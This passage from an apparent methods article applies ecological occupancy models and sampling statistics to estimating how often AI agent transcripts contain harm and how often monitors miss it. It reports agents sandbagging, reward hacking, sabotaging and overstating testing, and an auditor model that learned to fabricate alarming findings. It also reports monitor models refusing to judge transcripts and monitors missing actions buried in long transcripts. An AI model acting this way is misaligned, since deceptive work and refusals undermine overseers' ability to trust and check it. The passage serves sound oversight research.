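| Test | Hodoscope | Uniform random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (coding tasks that can't be solved honestly) | 4 | 91 | 23 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench (fixing real software faults) | 3 | 29 | 10 |

Both methods drew only from the group known to contain the misconduct, so the comparison doesn't count the work of finding that group. The misconduct was also much more common than in the running example. On ImpossibleBench it made up 1.1% of the group's actions, over 200 times the running example's share of harmful windows. Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when misconduct is equally common in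 every group.

Neither tool gives an unbiased rate of harmful actions, because transcripts don't have a known chance of being reviewed. Meerkat's agent decides where to look as it goes, and Hodoscope puts the most distinctive actions first. Stein and colleagues caution against overclaiming prevalence from their Terminal-Bench audit. A team that also wants a rate could use either tool's ranking as the risk score for a weighted random sample.

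### The running example with a shared template

To see how much clustering could help, suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the running example come from 100 templates with 100 transcripts each, and all 20 harmful transcripts share one template. The team doesn't know which one. It reads 16,000 random windows and keeps 4,000 reviews in reserve. If it finds a harmful window, it uses the reserve to read every fifth window of the 100 transcripts from that template. As before, reviewers recognise all the harm they read.

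The first stage reads 0.8% of all windows, and there are 100 harmful ones, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

After a hit, reading every fifth window is certain to catch each five-window episode in the group, so the team finds all 20. On average, this approach finds 0.55 × 20, or about 11 episodes, compared with 0.98 for a uniform check of 20,000 windows. But the chance of finding nothing rises from 37% to 45% because the first stage is smaller.

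The team can avoid most of this drawback. If the first 16,000 windows are harmless, it can keep reading at random until it gets a hit, then switch to that hit's group. The chance of finding nothing then returns to 37%, and the expected yield rises slightly to about 12. A false alarm would send the whole reserve to a harmless group, so a second reviewer should confirm the hit first.

These results depend heavily on how the harmful transcripts are arranged. The table shows calculated yields for the original plan, which uses the reserve only after a hit, and then to cover only one group.

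| Arrangement of the 20 harmful transcripts | Episodes found on average |
|---|---|
| All in one template | 11.0 |
| Ten in each of two templates | 5.7 |
| Four in each of five templates | 2.4 |
| Unrelated to template | 0.9 |
| Any arrangement, uniform check of 20,000 windows | 0.98 |

If the harmful transcripts are unrelated to template, the other 99 transcripts in the group contain only about 0.19 additional harmful ones on average. The plan then does slightly worse than a uniform check because it sometimes leaves the reserve unused. If the team spends the reserve on random windows whenever the first stage finds nothing, the two plans find almost exactly the same number of episodes.

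Reading every fifth window of 100 randomly chosen transcripts would find 0.2 episodes on average. Using the reserve on a group is therefore worthwhile if harm is more common there than in the whole collection, and the team doesn't need to know exactly how much more common. But it needs some reason to choose templates over users or scaffolds. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) notes that adaptive cluster sampling needs prior knowledge of a population's structure to be effective, and suggests a preliminary survey as one way to get it. When harm is this rare, a small survey will probably find none, so past incidents and deliberate tests are likely to be more informative.

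The value of the extra episodes depends on the team's purpose. Twenty episodes from one template may all have the same cause, such as a badly written instruction, and the first may be enough to identify it. The other 19 matter if someone has to work out which data leaked or which systems to repair.

The extra finds also do little to improve an estimate of prevalence. If the team fixed its rule in advance, it can use about 120 further reviews to measure how long each episode lasted, then divide the 20 harmful transcripts by their 0.55 chance of being found. The estimate is 36 harmful transcripts if there is a hit and zero otherwise. Its standard error is about 18, compared with about 20 for a uniform check that also measures the length of each episode it finds. The team finds 11 times as many episodes on average as the uniform check, but its estimate is only a tenth more precise.

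## How do you tell absence of harm from failure to see it?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. But both people and monitors miss some, so a transcript in which they found nothing may still contain harm. Ecologists have the same problem when they hear no frogs at a pond, because the frogs may be absent or may just not be calling. They usually visit each site several times and use the pattern of visits with and without calls to estimate how often a visit misses frogs that are present.

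### The occupancy model

*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) proposed what ecologists now call an occupancy model. A species occupies a site with probability ψ, and if it does, surveyors detect it on each visit with probability p. They record 1 for a detection and 0 for none, so if they detect the species only on the second of three visits, the site's history is 010.

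The model assumes that surveyors never report a species that isn't there. (In *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, Miller (2011) also allows for false detections.) A site with the history 010 must therefore be occupied, and the surveyors must have missed the species on the first and third visits:

Pr(010) = ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

The history 000 can arise in two ways. Either the site is occupied and all three visits failed, or it is empty:

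Pr(000) = ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these probabilities across all sites gives the likelihood of the whole survey. The estimates are the values of ψ and p that maximize this likelihood.

A single visit to each site can't separate how many sites a species occupies from how easy it is to detect. If surveyors find a species at 200 of 1,000 sites, it may occupy only those 200 and be detected on every visit, or occupy all 1,000 and be hard to find. The table compares three combinations that give the same result after one visit. It shows how many sites, on average, would have zero, one, two or three detections after three visits.

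| ψ | p | No detections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 608 | 216 | 144 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 |

Surveyors estimate p from sites with at least one detection, because they know that every 0 at those sites is a miss. In the second row, 392 such sites have 600 detections, or 1.53 per site, which is the average expected when p = 0.4. With that p, three visits detect the species at 78.4% of occupied sites. Dividing 392 by 0.784 gives an estimate of 500 occupied sites, 108 more than the surveyors found.

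MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to 29 wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers listened for frogs and toads for three minutes after sundown. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that toads occupied 49%. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been much higher or lower. For the spring peeper, a small frog, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers had heard it, because they seldom missed it over repeated visits.

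### A transcript as a site

In transcript review, each transcript is a site and each independent review is a visit. The model requires that no site becomes occupied or empty during the survey. This is hard to guarantee for ponds, but finished transcripts meet the requirement because they don't change.

In the running example, 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain harm, so ψ is 0.002. If each review has a 0.4 chance of detecting harm in a harmful transcript, three reviews detect it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784. If all three find nothing, the probability that the transcript still contains harm is:

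(0.002 × 0.6³) / (0.002 × 0.6³ + 0.998) ≈ 0.0004

A transcript that passed the three reviews has a 0.04% chance of containing harm, or about 1 in 2,300. An unreviewed transcript has only a 0.2% chance, so most of the confidence comes from how rare harm is, and very little from the reviews. If harm occurred in 20% of transcripts, one that passed the same reviews would still have a 5% chance of containing it.

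When a review covers only part of a transcript, p is the chance that the review reaches the harm multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises it. Reading every tenth window reaches a five-window episode half the time, so a reviewer who recognises a harmful window with probability 0.8 has a p of 0.4 for the transcript. A second review has to start from a new random point, because reading the same windows again would miss the same episodes.

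### Reviews that share blind spots

The 0.784 figure is correct only if the reviews are independent, meaning that a miss on the first doesn't make a miss on the second more likely. Three runs of the same monitor often aren't independent, because it may miss the same attack for the same reason each time.

Suppose a monitor recognises half of all harmful transcripts on 80% of runs and never recognises the other half. Its average detection probability, p, is 0.4, but three runs detect only 49.6% of harmful transcripts. Fitting an occupancy model would make matters worse, because repeated runs measure how consistent the monitor is and can't reveal harm it always misses. The transcripts where it detects any harm are flagged on about 80% of runs, so the model would estimate p at 0.8 and ψ, the share of transcripts containing harm, at 0.001, half its true value. A transcript that passed all three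 runs would appear to have a 0.0008% chance of containing harm, when the real chance is 0.1%, over 100 times higher.

What a team can conclude from finding nothing depends heavily on p, the chance that one review catches a harmful transcript, and on whether repeated reviews are independent. If three independent reviews of all 10,000 transcripts found no harm and p was 0.4, the team could rule out more than one harmful transcript with 95% confidence. If the second and third reviews always repeated the first one's verdict, there could be up to five at the same confidence level. If p was 0.04, there could be up to 24, even with independent reviews.

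Using a different model for each review should help, but different models can make the same mistake. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when an AI service had given one customer another customer's data. Two leading language models reviewed the test's 40 scenarios and approved them all. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a clue that both models had missed. Correcting the flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings.

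Some harm is invisible to every reviewer of a single transcript. If an assistant gives a customer a plausible delivery address that belongs to someone else, the transcript may look exactly like a correct one. Xu measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases approved. For any monitor that reads one transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

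Total variation distance measures how different harmful and harmless transcripts look. It is 0 when the two can't be told apart and 1 when they always can. At 0, no monitor can do better than chance, and reviewing the same transcript again doesn't help. All nine models that Xu tested scored about 50%. When Xu repeated the request with another customer's data changed and told the models to compare the two answers, they averaged 90%. When Xu only asked them to imagine the second run, they still scored at chance.

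Ecologists face dependence between visits too, particularly with automatic cameras. An animal that lingers in front of a camera can produce dozens of photographs that aren't independent detections. Surveyors commonly combine a camera's detections into one result per day or week, and some models let the chance of detection depend on whether there was a detection in the previous period. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026) treats each sequence of photographs as repeated views of one deer, which reduces 104,464 photographs to 17,471 sequences. Likewise, a monitor that flags five neighbouring windows of one episode has made only one detection of a harmful transcript.

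### When some harm is easier to see

The basic model also assumes that p is the same at every site. Frogs are easier to detect in ponds that have more of them, and harm is probably easier to detect in transcripts where it lasts longer. If a reviewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing each harmful window, the chance of detecting an episode of L windows is 1 − 0.9^L, which is 41% for five windows and over 99% for fifty. When a model uses a single value of p, the estimate comes mostly from the long episodes, which reviewers detect repeatedly, so the model overestimates p and underestimates how many transcripts contain harm.

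Ecologists deal with known differences by making p depend on measured conditions, called covariates. MacKenzie and colleagues use a logistic formula for this:

p = exp(b₀ + b₁x) / (1 + exp(b₀ + b₁x))

Here x is the condition, such as the air temperature during a visit, and b₀ and b₁ are estimated from the survey data. For spring peepers, models that included temperature fitted the data far better than those with a constant p, perhaps partly because the frogs call less as spring turns to summer.

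An oversight team could use transcript length, deployment or the monitor's settings in the same way. It couldn't use the length or position of the harmful episode, because it doesn't know these for transcripts where it found nothing. MacKenzie and colleagues likewise note that surveyors can't use conditions they can measure only when they detect the species. When the cause of the variation is unknown, they suggest dividing sites into unobserved groups with different values of p. This division can't reveal a group that reviewers never detect, such as the half of harmful transcripts that the monitor in the previous example always missed.

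### Too few cases to fit the model

The model needs enough detections to produce reliable estimates, which is a serious obstacle when ψ is 0.002. MacKenzie and colleagues tested it on simulated surveys of 20 to 60 sites, at least half of them occupied. With five or more visits per site and a p of at least 0.3, the estimates were reasonably accurate. With two visits, p had to be about 0.5 for similar accuracy. When p was low, the estimate of ψ was sometimes close to 1, because an empty site produces the same data as an occupied site where every visit failed to detect anything. The standard error of ψ was then misleadingly small.

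In the running example, reading every tenth window of a transcript takes 20 window reviews, so the budget of 20,000 covers three such readings of each of 333 transcripts. On average, fewer than one of these transcripts contains harm, and the team has a 59% chance of detecting none. If the team detects harm in just one of the 999 transcript reviews, the best-fitting values are ψ = 1 and p = 1/999, meaning that every transcript contains harm and reviewers almost never see it. The data are only 1.8 times as likely under these absurd values as under ψ = 0.004 and p = 0.4, so the data provide almost no evidence about which pair is right.

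Even if a monitor reviewed all 10,000 transcripts three times, it would flag only about 16 of them at least once. The 95% confidence interval for p would still run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, even if every assumption of the model held.

MacKenzie and colleagues suggest saving effort by visiting only some of the sites repeatedly, then applying the detection probability p estimated there to the sites visited once. This would work for common behaviour, such as agents overstating how much testing they did. For rarer harm, the sites visited repeatedly would probably include no cases from which to estimate p.

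Cohen and colleagues studied the body condition of deer by combining 92 human ratings with AI scores for all 104,464 photographs. Their model estimates what scores the AI tends to give for each true condition, so an 80% score doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being right. An oversight team could interpret monitor scores this way, but 92 randomly chosen transcripts would have only a 17% chance of including a harmful one. The team would have to get harmful examples from somewhere else, such as past incidents or deliberate tests, to learn how the monitor scores them.

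### What changes a monitor's detection probability

A monitor's p depends heavily on how much text it reads at once. *Classifier context rot* tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on transcripts in which a coding agent took a subtly dangerous action. The monitors missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. If a monitor misses 3% of such actions in short transcripts, doubling its miss rate would lower p from 0.97 to 0.94, and a thirtyfold increase would lower it to 0.10.

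Monitors were least likely to notice a harmful action in the middle of a long transcript, especially when they didn't reason before answering. Allowing more reasoning usually improved detection, although GPT-5.4 didn't benefit on one of the tests and Opus 4.6 didn't use all the extra reasoning it was allowed. A reminder to look for malicious actions, inserted after every tool call, helped monitors find obvious attacks but not subtler ones surrounded by a lot of harmless text.

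Length can also make harmless transcripts look suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) had seven Claude models rate simulated bank-transfer transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 5. Each malicious transcript had a nearly identical harmless counterpart. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two groups' average scores shrank almost to zero above 50,000 tokens, a tenth the length of a transcript in the running example. Changing the score that triggers a flag can't fix this, because the scores no longer separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

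Yang and colleagues largely restored the difference by splitting the work into two steps. One model extracted the relevant facts in neutral terms, such as who was authorised to receive money and who received it, and a second judged only those facts. With Sonnet 4.5, the difference in transcripts above 50,000 tokens was then more than 1.5 points for most types of violation. The weakest model gained little on the harder types, and the neutral summaries sometimes left out what made a pattern suspicious. The researchers also wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, which a team can't do for harms it hasn't thought of.

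The same study found that one older model refused to judge most transcripts of one kind of financial misconduct, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help. In an occupancy model, a refusal is a missed visit and should be left blank. Recording it as a 0 would treat an unjudged transcript as one that passed. Blanks are tolerable when they occur at random. In the simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, losing 20% of visits increased the standard error by only 11%. But when refusals are concentrated on one kind of harm, the remaining reviews reveal little about it.

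Longer transcripts make some monitors less accurate, but not all. Xu gave seven models two runs of the same task and a rule for comparing them, and varied the length from 2 to 64 turns. Two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which models would decline. These were older models doing a specialised comparison, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary monitoring. Still, the variation between models is a reason to test each monitor at the lengths it will read, rather than apply a standard correction for length.

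Monitors can also fail to use evidence that is plainly visible. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program identified every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy. In a matched comparison, telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A specific instruction like this could be an easy way to raise p for the harm it describes, but it would not raise p for other harms.

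### Reading in chunks

If a monitor misses harm because transcripts are long, a team can have it read them in pieces. A small experiment compared this with reading them whole, using GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor on 553 transcripts from MALT, a METR dataset of agent behaviour. The harmful transcripts showed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The monitor scored each transcript once as a whole, then in chunks of 20 consecutive messages, keeping the highest chunk score.

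When the monitor read transcripts in chunks, it caught about 93% of the cases of deliberately incomplete problem-solving that it had missed when reading whole transcripts, and about 86% of the missed cases in which an agent imitated a weaker model. Chunking made little difference for sabotage, and neither method caught any of the 70 transcripts of two other types of behaviour. The transcripts had at most 150,000 tokens, and in most cases the researchers who created them had instructed the agent to misbehave, so the gains could be quite different in real deployments.

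Dividing a transcript into chunks can also split a harmful episode. In the running example, dividing each 200-window transcript into ten chunks of 20 would split about 18% of five-window episodes. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by four windows would keep every such episode whole in at least one chunk, but would increase the amount of text to read by about a quarter. Even a larger overlap would not be enough to catch a false report that tests passed when the evidence is that no test appears anywhere in the transcript. The method of Yang and colleagues is better suited to these cases because its first stage collects facts from the whole transcript.

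Keeping the highest of several scores can also increase false alarms. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless transcript with ten chunks would have a 9.6% chance of at least one.

*Classifier context rot* tested another approach, in which the monitor stops at several points in the transcript and, each time, reads everything up to that point. A harmful action is then fairly recent in at least one reading, and the monitor still has the earlier context. More frequent checks improved detection, but the monitor has to read the early parts many times. Checking a 200-window transcript after every 20 windows would mean reading 1,100 windows, compared with 200 for separate chunks. The ten readings also aren't independent, because the same monitor rereads much of the same text.

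### Measuring detection with planted and recorded cases

The most direct way to estimate p is to give reviewers cases the team already knows are harmful. If they detect d of m cases, the estimate is d/m. Suppose the team in the running example plants 100 harmful windows among those it sends to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 70. The planted windows use 0.5% of the review budget, and the estimate is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.78.

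The upper bound on the number of harmful windows after a clean sample depends on p, the share of harmful windows that reviewers recognise. At p = 0.7, 20,000 clean random windows gave a bound of about 430, and using the lower end of the interval for p raises it to about 500. That difference is fairly small, but the planted windows used to estimate p may be easier to recognise than real ones. If reviewers recognised only 20% of real harmful windows, the bound would be 1,500, and planting more of the same easy cases would not reveal this lower rate.

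This is why GovAI asks companies to make their synthetic attacks realistic. There is some evidence that performance on one kind of case is a poor guide to performance on another. *Classifier context rot* found that training GPT-4.1 on artificial one-line attacks made it much better at finding similar attacks, but led to no statistically significant improvement on a more subtle kind. Xu found that GPT-4o mini did very well at detecting leaked data when it could compare two runs, but scored about 50% when it used the same method to detect flattery, where a model agrees with whatever the user believes.

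A team can make its planted cases more realistic by placing them at random positions in real transcripts of normal length. It should also vary how obvious the cases are and report the detection rate p separately for each level of obviousness. If a fifth of the cases are subtle, an overall rate of 80% could mean that reviewers catch 80% of both kinds, or that they catch every obvious case and no subtle ones.

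OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are less artificial because they contain actions that agents took during their work.

However, an incident enters the record only if someone or something noticed it. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious and a monitor catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and it catches 30%. The monitor's true p is 0.625, but if 90% of recorded incidents are obvious, a test on the record would give 0.885. Tests on past incidents show whether a system can catch known kinds of harm, but they probably overstate p for other kinds. Planted cases can include harms that nobody has seen in practice, so each method covers some of what the other misses.

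A detection rate is also less certain when it is measured on fewer test incidents. A rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96% with 50 incidents, and 88% to 92% with 1,000. If many of the 1,000 incidents had the same cause, the real uncertainty may be closer to the wider interval.

A test should also follow each case through the whole review process. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a person, although later filters can discard them. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filters keep 90% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of what they receive, then p for the whole process is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. A team that corrected its incident count using only the monitor's 95% would add about 5%, when it should add about 30%.

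## How do false alarms distort the measured rate?

False alarms make the measured rate of harm too high, and missed harm makes it too low. When harm is rare, false alarms usually have a much larger effect, because a monitor checks far more harmless transcripts than harmful ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the team in the running example has a monitor read all 10,000 transcripts. The monitor flags a harmful transcript with probability r = 0.85 (its detection probability) and a harmless one with probability f = 0.05 (its false positive rate).

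| | Transcripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Harmless | 9,980 | 499 | 9,481 |
| Total | 10,000 | 516 | 9,484 |

Only 17 of the 516 flags, or 3.3%, are real. The monitor flags 5.16% of transcripts, which is 26 times the true rate of 0.2%. In general, the share of flags that are real, called precision, depends on the prevalence θ as well as on the monitor:

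precision = rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

Catching every harmful transcript would add only three correct flags and raise precision to 3.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate f from 5% to about 0.17%. The original monitor's precision would be 65% if 10% of transcripts contained harm, and 94% on a test set where half did. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a very poor guide to precision in a deployment where harm is rare.

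### False positive rates in practice

The 5% in this example is realistic. When METR released its MALT dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts in October 2025, it reported that the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. METR chose 5% because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during one of its evaluations. A company with ten million transcripts would have about 500,000 false alarms at the same rate.

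Even measuring f is difficult, because it requires transcripts that are known to be harmless. METR presumed that 8,229 of the MALT runs were benign without reviewing them, and estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor tested on these runs would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%. METR avoided this problem by testing monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

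Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the transcripts. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a figure of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

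That ratio would be much worse for rarer harm. A monitor with r = 0.98 and f = 0.05 produces three false alarms for every two catches if about 3.3% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. At the running example's rate of 0.2%, it would produce about 51 false alarms for every two catches.

False positive rates also vary widely between models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 prompts and responses from six public datasets. When each model flagged anything it rated at least 50% likely to be reward hacking, false positive rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. In the running example, those rates would produce between about 220 and 3,500 false alarms.

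The four strongest models tested on all six datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two made up of long tool-use transcripts, than on the other four. The test also excluded anything over 32,000 tokens, while transcripts in the running example have 500,000. A team should therefore measure f on its own transcripts instead of using a benchmark figure.

A monitor's training can raise f too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it only for finding problems, it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it hadn't established. They kept false positives low by including models with nothing to find, which made up half the training cases in their best version.

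### Correcting the measured rate

If a team knows r and f, it can work backwards from the share of transcripts flagged, M, to the true prevalence. Flags come from harmful transcripts that the monitor catches and harmless ones that it misjudges:

M = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from both sides gives M − f = (r − f)θ, and therefore:

θ = (M − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, it gives (0.0516 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.2%, which is the true rate.

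The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f has a large effect. If f is really 5% but the team believes it is 4.8%, the estimate rises from 0.20% to 0.45%. If the team believes it is 5.2%, the estimate is negative. Errors in r matter far less. Assuming r is 0.70 instead of 0.85 raises the estimate only to 0.25%.

The table shows how many harmless transcripts the team would have to check to measure f well enough, if the monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the team knows r, and negative estimates count as zero.

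| Harmless transcripts checked | 95% interval for f | Corrected rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 0 to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0 to 0.7% |
| 280,000 | 4.92% to 5.08% | 0.1% to 0.3% |

Even knowing f exactly would not be enough here. The number of false flags among the 9,980 harmless transcripts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22, and there are only 17 real flags. This variation alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself.

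Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable for catching nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That is reasonable for common behaviour, because at a true rate of 10%, the same error of 0.2 percentage points in f would change the estimate only to 10.2%. For harm at a rate of 0.2%, auditors are less reliable for estimating prevalence than for finding cases, since the flags at least include the 17 real ones.

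False alarms can distort the rate of violating content that Pinterest measures each day. Dobi and colleagues warn that when 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the measured violations false. Missed violations distort the rate much less, because a labeller that misses 10% of them lowers it by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore designs its labelling prompts to minimise false positives while still catching an acceptable share of violations.

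Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, f is 97% of the measured rate. To keep f below a tenth, the monitor could make no more than about two false alarms per 10,000 transcripts.

Pinterest estimates r and f by having people check a random subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample. A test set chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates if, for example, risky content is harder to judge. An oversight team can estimate f the same way, since nearly every transcript it draws will be harmless. It still needs planted cases to estimate r, because so few random transcripts contain harmful actions.

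### Confirming flags by hand

A more direct remedy is to have people check the flags and count only those they confirm. This removes most false alarms without requiring an estimate of f, but it is slow. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had 90 minutes for each record of a research experiment, with help from an AI-written audit and a coding assistant. Spending that long on each of the 516 flags would take 774 hours, almost half a reviewer's working year.

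If the team only needs to estimate prevalence, it can check a random 100 of the flagged transcripts, which would take 150 hours. It would find about three real cases and estimate that 17 of the 516 flags are real. Dividing by r to account for missed cases gives 20 harmful transcripts, with a standard error of about 10 transcripts, or 0.1 percentage points. This estimate is much more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, even with f known perfectly, because reviewers separate real flags from false ones, while the correction only subtracts the average number of false ones.

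Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 499 false flags, five of the 22 confirmed cases would be false. Reviewers may also become less attentive when almost every flag is false. Voss describes an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers missed about 7% of targets when these were common, but 30% or more when they were rare. If reviewers dismissed 30% of the 17 real flags, only about 12 would remain. The sabotage auditors knew that half their records contained sabotage, so their performance may not carry over to a queue where 3% do. Planting harmful cases in the queue would make them less rare.

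Reviewers can also dismiss a harmful transcript because the monitor flagged it for the wrong reason. A reviewer who checks only the flagged window would correctly reject it and miss the harm elsewhere in the transcript. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* accounts for a similar mistake in wildlife surveys, in which a species is present but the classifier has responded to some other signal.

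### When error rates are known only within bounds

A team that can't measure r and f exactly may still be able to rule out some values. Suppose it knows that r is between 0.70 and 0.95 and f is between 4.9% and 5.1%. With 5.16% of transcripts flagged, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence between 0.07% and 0.40%. If f could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, the range would be 0 to 1.8%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such bounds into the estimate itself. They combine a small set of cases that both people and an AI judge have labelled with a large set that only the judge has labelled. Each case in the small set has one of four outcomes:

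| | Judge flags it | Judge clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | θr | θ(1 − r) |
| Harmless | (1 − θ)f | (1 − θ)(1 − f) |

In the large set, the judge flags a case with probability M and clears it with probability 1 − M. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observed labels and finds the values of θ, r and f that make the product largest. It restricts r and f to intervals calculated from the small set, which prevents a few unusual human labels from producing implausible error rates. These intervals narrow as people label more cases.

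Shen and colleagues tested this constrained maximum likelihood method on toxic comments and unsafe model responses. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other leading methods. A version that allowed the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels.

If the team fixes r or f at a wrong value, the estimate will be biased, and collecting more data won't correct it. Shen and colleagues show that, for small errors, a mistake in f causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal mistake in r. In the running example, this ratio is 499. The limits on r would again have to come from planted cases.

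### Occupancy models with false detections

The basic occupancy model treats every site with a detection as occupied. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, warned that even low false positive rates can severely bias the model's estimates. Suppose the monitor in the running example reads every transcript three times, with independent errors. It would flag about 1,443 transcripts at least once, and most of them only once. From this pattern, the basic model would estimate that about 75% of transcripts contain harm and that the monitor rarely detects it.

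Royle and Link's model allows detections at empty sites as well. If a monitor flags a transcript on d of k readings, the probability of that particular sequence of results is:

ψ × r^d × (1 − r)^(k − d) + (1 − ψ) × f^d × (1 − f)^(k − d)

Here ψ is the share of transcripts that contain harm. In this model, most single flags can now be false alarms. On average, about 12 harmful transcripts and one harmless transcript would be flagged on all three readings.

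This works only if false alarms are independent. If the monitor flagged the same 499 harmless transcripts every time, they would look just like harmful ones, and the estimate of ψ would be about 5%.

The data also can't show which group is harmful. A ψ of 0.2% with r = 0.85 and f = 0.05 fits exactly as well as a ψ of 99.8% with r and f swapped. Ecologists resolve this with extra information. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* lists three kinds of model, in which surveyors confirm the true state of some sites, calibrate the detector's error rate, or confirm some of the detections. An oversight team could review some transcripts in full, test the monitor on known harmless ones, or check a sample of flags. Miller's model assumes that some detections are certain. For data theft, these could be cases where network records show that the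 data left the company.

False detections distort the results less when the species is common. In *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species*, surveyors looking for pikas, small relatives of rabbits, misidentified an average of 4.3% of calls. Ignoring these errors raised estimated occupancy by 9%. The surveyors also relied on other signs, mainly fresh droppings, which probably helped limit the effect.

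These models can also fail to produce usable estimates. In *Mislabeled and Misunderstood*, a study of large mammals in India, the false-positive models did not converge properly, so the researchers returned to the basic model and counted every uncertain detection as a non-detection. An oversight team could likewise count only confirmed flags, though this would lower the detection probability.

### Confirmation before expansion

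In an adaptive design, a false alarm also sends reviewers to read more harmless material. Suppose the team reads 20,000 random windows, and reviewers mistake one in every 1,000 harmless windows for a harmful one. They would report about 20 false hits and, on average, one real one. If every hit led them to read the other 199 windows of the transcript, the false hits would use about 4,000 reviews, a fifth of the budget. Someone else could first check all 21 hits in only 21 reviews, or perhaps a few hundred if each hit needed some surrounding context.

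False alarms can make harm appear to cluster. If the team uses the monitor with f = 0.05 to search 100 harmless transcripts from the same template, it should expect about five flags. If it mistakes those flags for real harm, it might expand the search again to the same users' other transcripts, where it would get more false flags.

The estimators for adaptive sampling require the team to know which units belong to each network. A false hit can join two separate harmful episodes or make one look longer than it was, which gives the wrong inclusion probability. The team should therefore expand the sample only around confirmed findings, and apply the same standard to every window it reads. The confirmation should come from a person or a different kind of check, not from a rerun of the same monitor.

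## Which part should be read next, and when can reading stop?

In most of the designs so far, the team decides what to read before it starts. Adaptive cluster sampling changes the plan only after a review finds a harmful action, and when harm is rare, nearly every review finds none. A sequential design also uses the harmless results. After each review or small batch, the team updates its beliefs and uses them to pick the next window and decide whether to continue.

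### Four rules for choosing the next window

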